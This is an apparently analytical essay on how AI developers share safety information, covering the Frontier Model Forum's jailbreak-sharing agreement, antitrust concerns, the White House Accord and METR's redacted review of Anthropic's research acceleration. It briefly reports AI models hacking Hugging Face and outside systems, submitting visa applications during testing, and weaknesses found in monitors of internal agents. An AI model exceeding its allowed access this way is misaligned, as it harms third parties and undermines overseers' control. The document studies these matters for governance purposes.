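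Signatories must measure and report their detectors' error rates, but the code doesn't clearly require them to show those rates to users. It lets regulators request the documentation. California's law requires companies to collect feedback on how well their tools work and doesn't mention error rates.

A human rights group in a poorer country can now check a clip for four companies' watermarks for free, which it couldn't do when Leibowicz and colleagues wrote. The portal is available worldwide but only in English (Kitson, 2026, *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*). The EU code's guarantee of unlimited checks covers access within the Union, so a group elsewhere can't rely on it. If the clip came from an open-weight generator with the watermark switched off, the group would need a trained detector or a forensic expert, and neither law gives it a right to one.

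## Confidential sharing between competing AI developers

Companies that sign the EU's code promise to make their watermark detectors work together, but the code doesn't require them to cooperate when one of them finds a new way past a model's safeguards. The same method may work on several companies' models, and an attacker blocked by one company can open an account with another. A developer that finds a weakness first therefore has to decide whether to help its competitors fix it too. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement for doing this privately since March 2025.

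### Why rivals hold back

Some invented figures illustrate the basic problem. Suppose six companies each discover one important weakness a year. The discoverer loses 3 units by explaining it to the others, through staff time, legal review and lost advantage, but saves each of the other five companies 2 units of harm. If everyone shares, each company gains 10 units from the others' warnings and loses 3 by giving its own, for a net gain of 7. But a company that keeps its own discovery secret while the others share gains the full 10. If all six keep their discoveries secret for this reason, none of them gains anything.

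Companies can discourage such free-riding by no longer warning a member that never contributes, which is easier among six companies than among sixty. Free-riders are still hard to identify, because a company that reports nothing may have found nothing. Companies may also have a selfish reason to care about their rivals' safety, since a disaster at one could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all. If protecting each of its five rivals is worth 1 unit to the discoverer, it gains 5 units by sharing and loses 3, so sharing is worthwhile even if nobody returns the favour.

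Liability is another obstacle to sharing. A company that warns its rivals about a dangerous flaw creates a dated record that it knew about the flaw, and people later harmed by the flaw may be able to use that record in court. Companies that receive the warning also take on legal risk, since they can no longer claim they didn't know about the flaw if they do nothing. Developers have good reason to think about lawsuits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

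Trade secrets also make companies cautious, because explaining why a safeguard failed may reveal how the developer built it. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret, so companies need a confidentiality agreement before they share one. Even with an agreement, a rival's engineers could be influenced by what they have read when they do their own work.

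Developers also worry about regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear "regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage, or legal liability".

### Competition law

Competitors also risk antitrust lawsuits over what they agree on. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs say a joint slowdown in AI development would illegally restrain competition. The possible victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

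AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow down for safety need special protection. Most of those it quoted, all anonymously, opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Justice Department could provide that guidance through a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it expects to challenge their plans. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name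 of safety. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would endanger the public.

Telling a rival about a flaw is much easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow down, because the rival goes on competing with a safer product. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The difficult cases are probably those about unreleased models. A company that tells its competitors that its next model can carry out a serious cyberattack also reveals how far ahead it is, and they might adjust their release dates. A business review letter from the Justice Department on what companies may say about them would be useful,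 and it wouldn't require the department to approve a slowdown.

### What the Forum's members agreed

The Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to set up information sharing since its launch in July 2023, but it announced an agreement to do so only on 28 March 2025. Members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the agreement should cover and which legal protections it needed. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

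Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share three kinds of information that the Forum treats as sensitive: vulnerabilities, threats and what it calls capabilities of concern. The examples in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* include jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Members can also share the technical traces of an attack, or report that a model can act autonomously or help make nuclear weapons.

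The agreement gives members a channel for sharing this information but does not require them to use it. The Forum kept the scope narrow to connect teams working on the same few dangers without overwhelming them with reports about every problem an AI product can have.

The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public accounts contain little about how these systems work and don't cover who inside a company may see a shared item, how soon a member should pass on an urgent warning, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

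### One jailbreak, from discovery to use

Suppose Companies A and B are both members of the Forum, and researchers at A find a jailbreak that makes A's model give detailed help with a cyberattack. The jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, so A may share it. A sends the prompt and an explanation to B's safety team through the Forum's confidential channel. B's team tries the prompt on its own model and finds that it works there too.

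The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which B may use what it has learned:

| Permitted purpose | What Company B might do with the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the attackers who use it |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses it successfully |
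| Model evaluations | Add it to the tests for the next model |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block it |
| Safety research | Study why it works on two different models |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal safety rules |
| Monitoring and detection | Flag accounts that try it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its other products for the same weakness |

B may not use the jailbreak for anything else, such as an advertisement about how easily A's model goes wrong. These limits reassure A that it won't lose customers by sharing the jailbreak, and they make the exchange easier to defend under competition law.

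The limits seem workable for a jailbreak, because a company has few other uses for one. They are much weaker for a capability of concern. If A reveals that a new training method unexpectedly made its model good at hacking, the limits allow B's safety team to use this only to prepare better tests. But B's managers have also learned that the method works, and nobody could prove that this influenced their next training run. In Bostrom's terms, A has given its rival an idea hazard, as well as a competitive advantage.

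The Forum's first exchanges avoided most of this difficulty. Before the agreement was announced, the Forum briefed members on lessons from other members' published work, including OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models and several jailbreaks from Anthropic. The briefings brought these findings to researchers at other companies but revealed little that wasn't already public, so they don't show how willing members are to share something embarrassing or commercially valuable.

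### What members say they have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 covers the first year of the agreement. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety procedures, which the Forum said had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning questions that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. These resources include advice on how models should answer and datasets for testing the models.

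The Forum plans to develop and share tools that would help others working on AI safety but are "too sensitive to release publicly given their associated information hazards". This secrecy is reasonable for a collection of working jailbreaks, which an attacker could use immediately. The collection would also be worth stealing, since one break-in could yield attacks on several companies' models.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers and is looking into sharing with governments. In the May issue brief, it called the first year's results "promising" and said they included concrete improvements at member companies.

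Outsiders can't check these claims. The Forum hasn't said how many items members exchanged, how many members contributed, or how many flaws anyone fixed as a result. No one seems to have studied the agreement independently. The claims are plausible, because engineers can usually do something useful with a working jailbreak. But they would also be true if two companies had done nearly all the sharing, or if most of the jailbreaks were already circulating online.

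The Forum could publish better evidence without helping attackers. It could report the number of items shared in each category, how many members contributed at least one, and the median time between a warning and a fix. A month after a warning, an outside tester bound by confidentiality could also run a random sample of the shared jailbreaks against every member's model and publish the overall success rate. That would show whether members act on the warnings they receive.

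Another weakness of the Forum's channel is that a company is unlikely to pass a warning on to its competitors if it doesn't take the warning seriously itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This doesn't show that the channel failed in that case.

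### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's issue brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. If a hospital's AI system starts deleting records, for example, the developer's engineers have to stop the deletions. The developer may also have to report the incident to a regulator, and it can help other developers by telling them why it happened.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
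|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set definition | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who tells whom | Companies, researchers and governments tell one another | Usually a company tells an authority | The company's own teams work with whoever can help |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let an authority see what is going wrong | To contain the damage and recover |
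| Usual basis | Trust | Law, regulation or a formal agreement | Necessity |

The Frontier Model Forum argues that combining sharing with reporting makes companies less candid. If telling other companies about a problem could trigger a duty to tell a regulator, companies will "rationally limit what they share". They would probably start by withholding near misses and odd results that might mean nothing. These are often the most useful for preventing an accident, because they come before it.

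It also warns against vague definitions of an incident. One company might report every strange output while another reported almost nothing, so the authority couldn't compare their reports. A deadline that is too short can force a company to guess at the cause of an incident. The authority may also lack staff who can act on the reports it receives.

These are sensible points, but they come from an association of companies that would have to file the reports, and narrower definitions and longer deadlines would make reporting easier for them. The Forum also wants these companies to help write the definitions, which makes sense as long as they don't get the final say.

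The best argument for compulsory reports is that a company has the least reason to volunteer information when it has done something badly wrong. Warning other developers also doesn't necessarily help the victims, since neither Hugging Face nor the US State Department is a member of the Forum. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. That incident prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

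Voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting can coexist if the duty to report depends on what happened, not on whom the company has told. A developer whose model breaks into a hospital's computer systems would have to report it whether or not it had warned the Forum. Telling the Forum about a worrying test result would not create a new duty to report. Reporting laws could state this explicitly, which would answer most of the Forum's objection. Deciding what a company should do when it learns through the Forum that a rival has hidden a serious incident would be harder. Requiring it to report the rival would make members less open with one another, but if it had to keep quiet, the agreement would help the rival hide the incident.

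### Protection for people who disclose

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts considered similar problems with risk models, which estimate how an AI system's abilities could lead to real harm. Building a good risk model requires information that companies prefer to keep to themselves.

Participants supported tiered disclosure, in which many people would see a risk model's general conclusions but only trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact figures, which are also more sensitive. The Forum could treat a jailbreak the same way. It might announce publicly that a type of attack exists, explain the weakness to any developer that asks, and give the working prompts only to companies that have signed the agreement.

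The workshop also suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for someone who discloses a risk in good faith before a fix exists. Jackson and colleagues point out that without one, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that others need. But a safe harbour could also protect careless companies. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks "robust legal liability" is one of the few things that can reduce the harms of AI. Both concerns can be met if the law protects the disclosure and not the conduct behind it. A court could then refuse to treat a company's warning as evidence against it, but still hold the company responsible if other evidence showed that it had knowingly released a dangerous model.

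Some participants wanted a trusted third party outside government and industry to handle the exchange. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines had hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. American aviation also requires accident reports, so the two kinds of system can coexist. A similar body for AI could remove a company's name from a report before passing on the lesson. But there are so few leading developers that readers might easily guess which one had the problem.

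These proposals are the opinions of a small group of experts, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. But they address a weakness of the Forum, which depends on its members to exist and is also the only public judge of how well they share information.

### A closed group or an open one

The Forum works differently from a multi-stakeholder body such as the Partnership on AI, which consulted more than 100 stakeholders about its synthetic media framework.

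| | The Forum's closed group | A multi-stakeholder body |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to agree on rules, but able to pass on a warning quickly afterwards | Slow to agree on rules, and not set up for urgent warnings |
| Detail | Working attacks and suspected attackers | Mostly principles and case studies that anyone may read |
| Legitimacy | Low, since members make the rules and describe their own success | Higher, since campaigners, researchers and newsrooms take part |
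| Who is excluded | Other developers, outside researchers, civil society and the public | People who weren't invited or can't spare the time |

The closed group's advantage is that its members can exchange details that no one could safely give to 100 organisations. If each recipient of a jailbreak independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients, 33% with 20 and 87% with 100. The closed group was no faster at agreeing on rules, however. Its members signed 20 months after the Forum's launch, while the Partnership drafted its framework in about a year.

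Keeping the group small leaves other companies' users unprotected. An attacker who can no longer use a jailbreak on the six members' models can try it on another company's. The Forum is therefore right to start its expansion with other frontier developers. It will have to decide whether to include Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are used worldwide. Those models' users need protection too, but American officials might object to giving Chinese companies details of American models' weaknesses.

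Excluding civil society matters because campaign groups might have useful views on which dangers the agreement should cover or what members should publish about their results. They don't need to see a working jailbreak, and could probably do little with one. Jackson and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which broad participation adds legitimacy but makes agreement harder, while a small specialist group works better but may struggle to win trust. The Forum could reduce this problem by letting outsiders help set the rules while only members exchange the dangerous details.

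### The planned Standards Authority

Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly want to go further and are planning a safety standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information in September 2026, cited people familiar with the matter and reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

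*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan for a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Next Web, which published the article, had not independently verified the original report of these details.

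The reported model for the AI body is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA gets most of its authority from its power to fine or expel firms and from its oversight by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports describe no enforcement powers for the AI body, and the government would have no role in it.

Even so, common standards for reporting incidents could make sharing easier. If companies used the same definitions, a member of the Forum could tell whether a rival's "serious incident" was worse than its own. But the reports of these plans rely on unnamed sources, and the companies may change or abandon the plans. It is also unclear whether incident reports would go to the new body, to other companies or to the public.

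### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is a public document that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describe the commitments as voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

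The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", Basu reports. Each company is supposed to control and monitor its own models, give the responsible staff enough power to stop the models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent committee of its board review the results.

The companies later agreed on dates, which the White House published in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company has promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by the same date. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors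 to finish their work.

None of these commitments requires a company to share safety information with its competitors. Rivals may learn something about one another's plans from the published roadmaps, but these are unlikely to contain a working jailbreak or an attacker's name. Auditors could notice the same flaw at two companies, but confidentiality agreements will presumably stop them from telling either one about the other. The accord could have allowed auditors to report dangerous flaws through a channel such as the Forum's, without naming the company.

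The accord and the Forum also differ in membership. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both. Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum, while xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed only the accord. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak that also works on xAI's model, the Forum's original agreement doesn't let Anthropic warn xAI through the members' channel, and the accord doesn't require Anthropic to warn xAI another way.

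## Redacted safety reports, outside reviewers and disclosure laws

Six companies promised to hire auditors after signing the White House Accord. These auditors will read material that the public never sees, so the public will have to rely on what the companies let the auditors repeat. Anthropic has already tried a similar arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

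### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

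Few outsiders have seen as much of a leading developer's work as METR saw of Anthropic's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that the material included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from the company's records and what employees told it.

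METR's main public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

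METR also drew on the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers someone can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work.

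METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A person who codes 12 times faster may still have to wait as long as before for a training run.

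Anyone without access to the unreleased models could reasonably have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz explains that the released models alone are consistent with progress jumping once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continuing at its old rate. The newer internal models make that much harder to believe. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

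### What readers could not check

Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to redact from METR's report. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR did both at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

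| Question | What METR could publish | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | The index analysis and its range of results | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | A rough estimate of 80%, with some remarks from staff | Part of the evidence for choosing between explanations |
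| Will something slow it down? | The conclusion that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way over the next year | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |
| How does Anthropic divide its computing between capabilities and safety? | That Anthropic dropped the planned check | Nothing, because METR reached no conclusion |

The redactions matter more because the missing evidence took judgement to interpret. METR explains that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Other experts might have combined them differently. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

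The last row of the table shows a cancelled check rather than a redaction. Anthropic dropped the check on its computing midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any view. A rule about redactions doesn't stop a company from ending an inquiry early, because there is no finding yet to remove. METR told readers about the dropped check, which is probably the best an evaluator can do without a legal right to the data.

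METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### A safety reason, a commercial reason or both

Anthropic says it withheld the information because it could accelerate other developers. That can be a safety reason for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been calling since September for the industry to "pace the frontier". The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so the missing evidence is a competitiveness hazard in Bostrom's sense.

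Anthropic has been fairly open about redacting partly for commercial reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it distinguishes information that malicious actors could use from commercially sensitive information, such as computing and training information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up, but he didn't suggest that they would help a terrorist or a criminal.

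The answer is both, and an outsider can learn more from the company's actions than from its explanation. One test is whether the company will show the material to someone with no AI models of their own to improve.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full safety report or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied by letter on 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the missing evidence, calling it "highly commercially sensitive". White gave the same reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work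 hard to verify.

Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee. He also thought that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is right. Concern about rivals explains why Anthropic wouldn't publish the evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a committee of legislators from reading it in a locked room. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee might leak, or that its members would need outside experts to interpret the figures, but White raised neither objection in the letter. If Anthropic refuses the second request too, it should at least say which protections would have been enough. Mowshowitz,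 who praises the company for allowing the investigation at all, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

Another test is whether the redactions favour the company, and the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that AI was accelerating research and disclose the abandoned check, neither of which makes the company look especially cautious. But Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. If that is right, the redactions made the situation look less alarming, whatever the reason for them.

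How much a passage would help a rival also depends on whether it explains how to do something. A description of a better training method would help directly. An estimate of how much training methods have improved overall would mainly reveal that improvements exist, which every leading developer already assumes. The published conclusion has some of the same effect, since it shows rivals that using AI for research is worthwhile. Evidence about bottlenecks falls in between, because it could show a rival where to spend money. Readers can't see these differences when a developer gives the same reason for every redaction.

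### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models. METR reviewed one part of the latest report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it published on the same day as its main assessment. METR had also read a private version of the report, so it could compare the public version with the private one.

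According to Brinsa, the public version of August 2026 said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

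The public wording was technically consistent with 1.97, but it was misleading on an important point, because Anthropic's safety policy treated an acceleration of about that size as an early warning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

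Anthropic left a sentence out of the public version in which it admitted uncertainty, and readers needed that sentence to interpret the number. The sentence contained no information about how to build a model, so secrecy about training can't explain the omission. Without access to the private version, METR could have complained only that the public claim was vague.

### What earlier reviews covered

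METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports a year earlier. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. When METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it again read the full text and discussed the redactions Anthropic had made for the public version.

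A reviewer who can read everything may still assess only some of a company's decisions to withhold information. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that the company summarised but did not publish, including internal tests and a survey of how employees used AI. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report, and that it did not assess whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A company can avoid visible redactions by leaving sensitive material out of the report from the start, and then nothing in the report shows readers that it is missing.

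That review also found that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the public report could hardly have caught. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but mostly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

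It is useful for a reviewer to be able to endorse a report's conclusion while also criticizing the report. The endorsement alone would have sounded like approval of the report, and the criticisms alone would have made the model sound dangerous.

When redactions don't affect a finding, a short statement saying so can be enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It opens by stating that, except where METR noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but the statement makes clear what they are taking on trust.

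### Evaluators who work inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet and never see how its developer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the company's own offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

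Having evaluators work on site can reduce information hazards, because the most sensitive records never have to leave the building. It also creates a hazard, because evaluators will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated teams, limiting what they take out, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

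Two trials came before the assessment of Anthropic's research:

- In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company didn't know about.
- In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

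Charnock and colleagues would give a company only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. The company would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any request for information. Detailed public reports would appear at least every three months.

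Anthropic's agreement with METR had one of these features, the statement about whether redactions mattered. But the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, and a right that broad makes it hard to enforce a ban on removing unfavourable findings. Almost any embarrassing number about a company's internal work is also commercially sensitive, so the company can give a respectable reason for removing it. The ban works only if someone other than the company decides whether that reason is good enough.

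Charnock and colleagues propose escalating disagreements within the company and, if necessary, beyond it. A named senior employee would have to respond to the evaluator's findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government if nothing else worked. This would also help with redaction disputes, but a company's board has the same commercial interests as its managers, so a government body that can read the disputed passage is in a better position to judge.

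In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing more. Cotra says that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator who certifies that a company is safe is mostly offering an opinion. Readers should be able to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, in Cotra's view, without having to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

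Cotra argues that competitors need the evidence in safety reports. Because private sharing is so difficult, researchers mostly learn from their rivals' public reports, which usually contain too little detail to copy. Publishing the details also brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but don't profit from faster AI development, and it lets everyone see which evaluators are competent.

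Anthropic and Cotra are mostly talking about different details when they seem to disagree about whether it is good for competitors to learn from these reports. A method of monitoring AI agents makes a rival's products safer, while a method of training models faster helps the rival release its next model sooner. An agreement could make publication the default for monitoring methods and require the company to justify each redaction of training methods. Some evidence would fit both categories. Even Cotra's standard allows for exceptions, since METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident left out the team's prompts and code.

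### Making a redaction easier to judge

METR's assessment had a reader who saw much of the hidden evidence and a public table of what was missing. It lacked an independent decision on each redaction. Suppose that Anthropic had attached an entry like this one, which is invented, to every passage it removed:

| Part of the entry | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| What is missing | An estimate of how much one stage of training has improved |
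| Reason | Trade secret; a competitor could use it to choose research projects |
| Does a conclusion depend on it? | Yes, the estimate of how much AI contributes |
| Does the reviewer accept the reason? | Yes for the figure, no for the sentence explaining how uncertain it is |
| When the company will reconsider | November 2027 |

The fourth row is the most important because it separates a secret that deserves protection from the sentence next to it. It would also have been useful in August, when the missing sentence was about uncertainty. The entry requires the company to give up some secrecy, and METR found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid. In those cases, the reviewer could give the full entry to a regulator and publish only the number of passages involved. Navaie's procedure for research papers, described earlier, uses a similar log.

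A time limit matters because this kind of evidence gets old quickly. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones closely, so a training improvement that gave a company an advantage in November 2026 may be widely known by the end of 2027. A year would be a sensible first limit for commercial secrets about the speed of research. The company could ask for longer, but would have to persuade the reviewer that competitors had not caught up. White's letter promises only that Anthropic will "continue to assess" the trade-off.

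Expiry dates on redactions suit commercial secrets better than knowledge that stays dangerous. A company that cites competition as its reason for redacting should therefore expect a deadline for disclosing the text, while one that cites safety should expect more questions about who could be hurt.

Reviewers also need protection, because companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting one that complains, as METR itself recognises. Anthropic's October update says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This removes one source of pressure, but evaluators still depend on the company for access. Giving more than one evaluator the right to see the same documents would help, since the company would find it harder to drop them all.

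### What the law requires and what it lets companies withhold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

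SB 53 lets a company redact the documents that the Act requires it to publish. The company may do this to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without giving away the secret, and keep the removed information for five years. Because the Act permits redactions to protect trade secrets, a company doesn't need to present a commercial redaction as a safety measure. These rules don't cover an assessment that METR publishes voluntarily.

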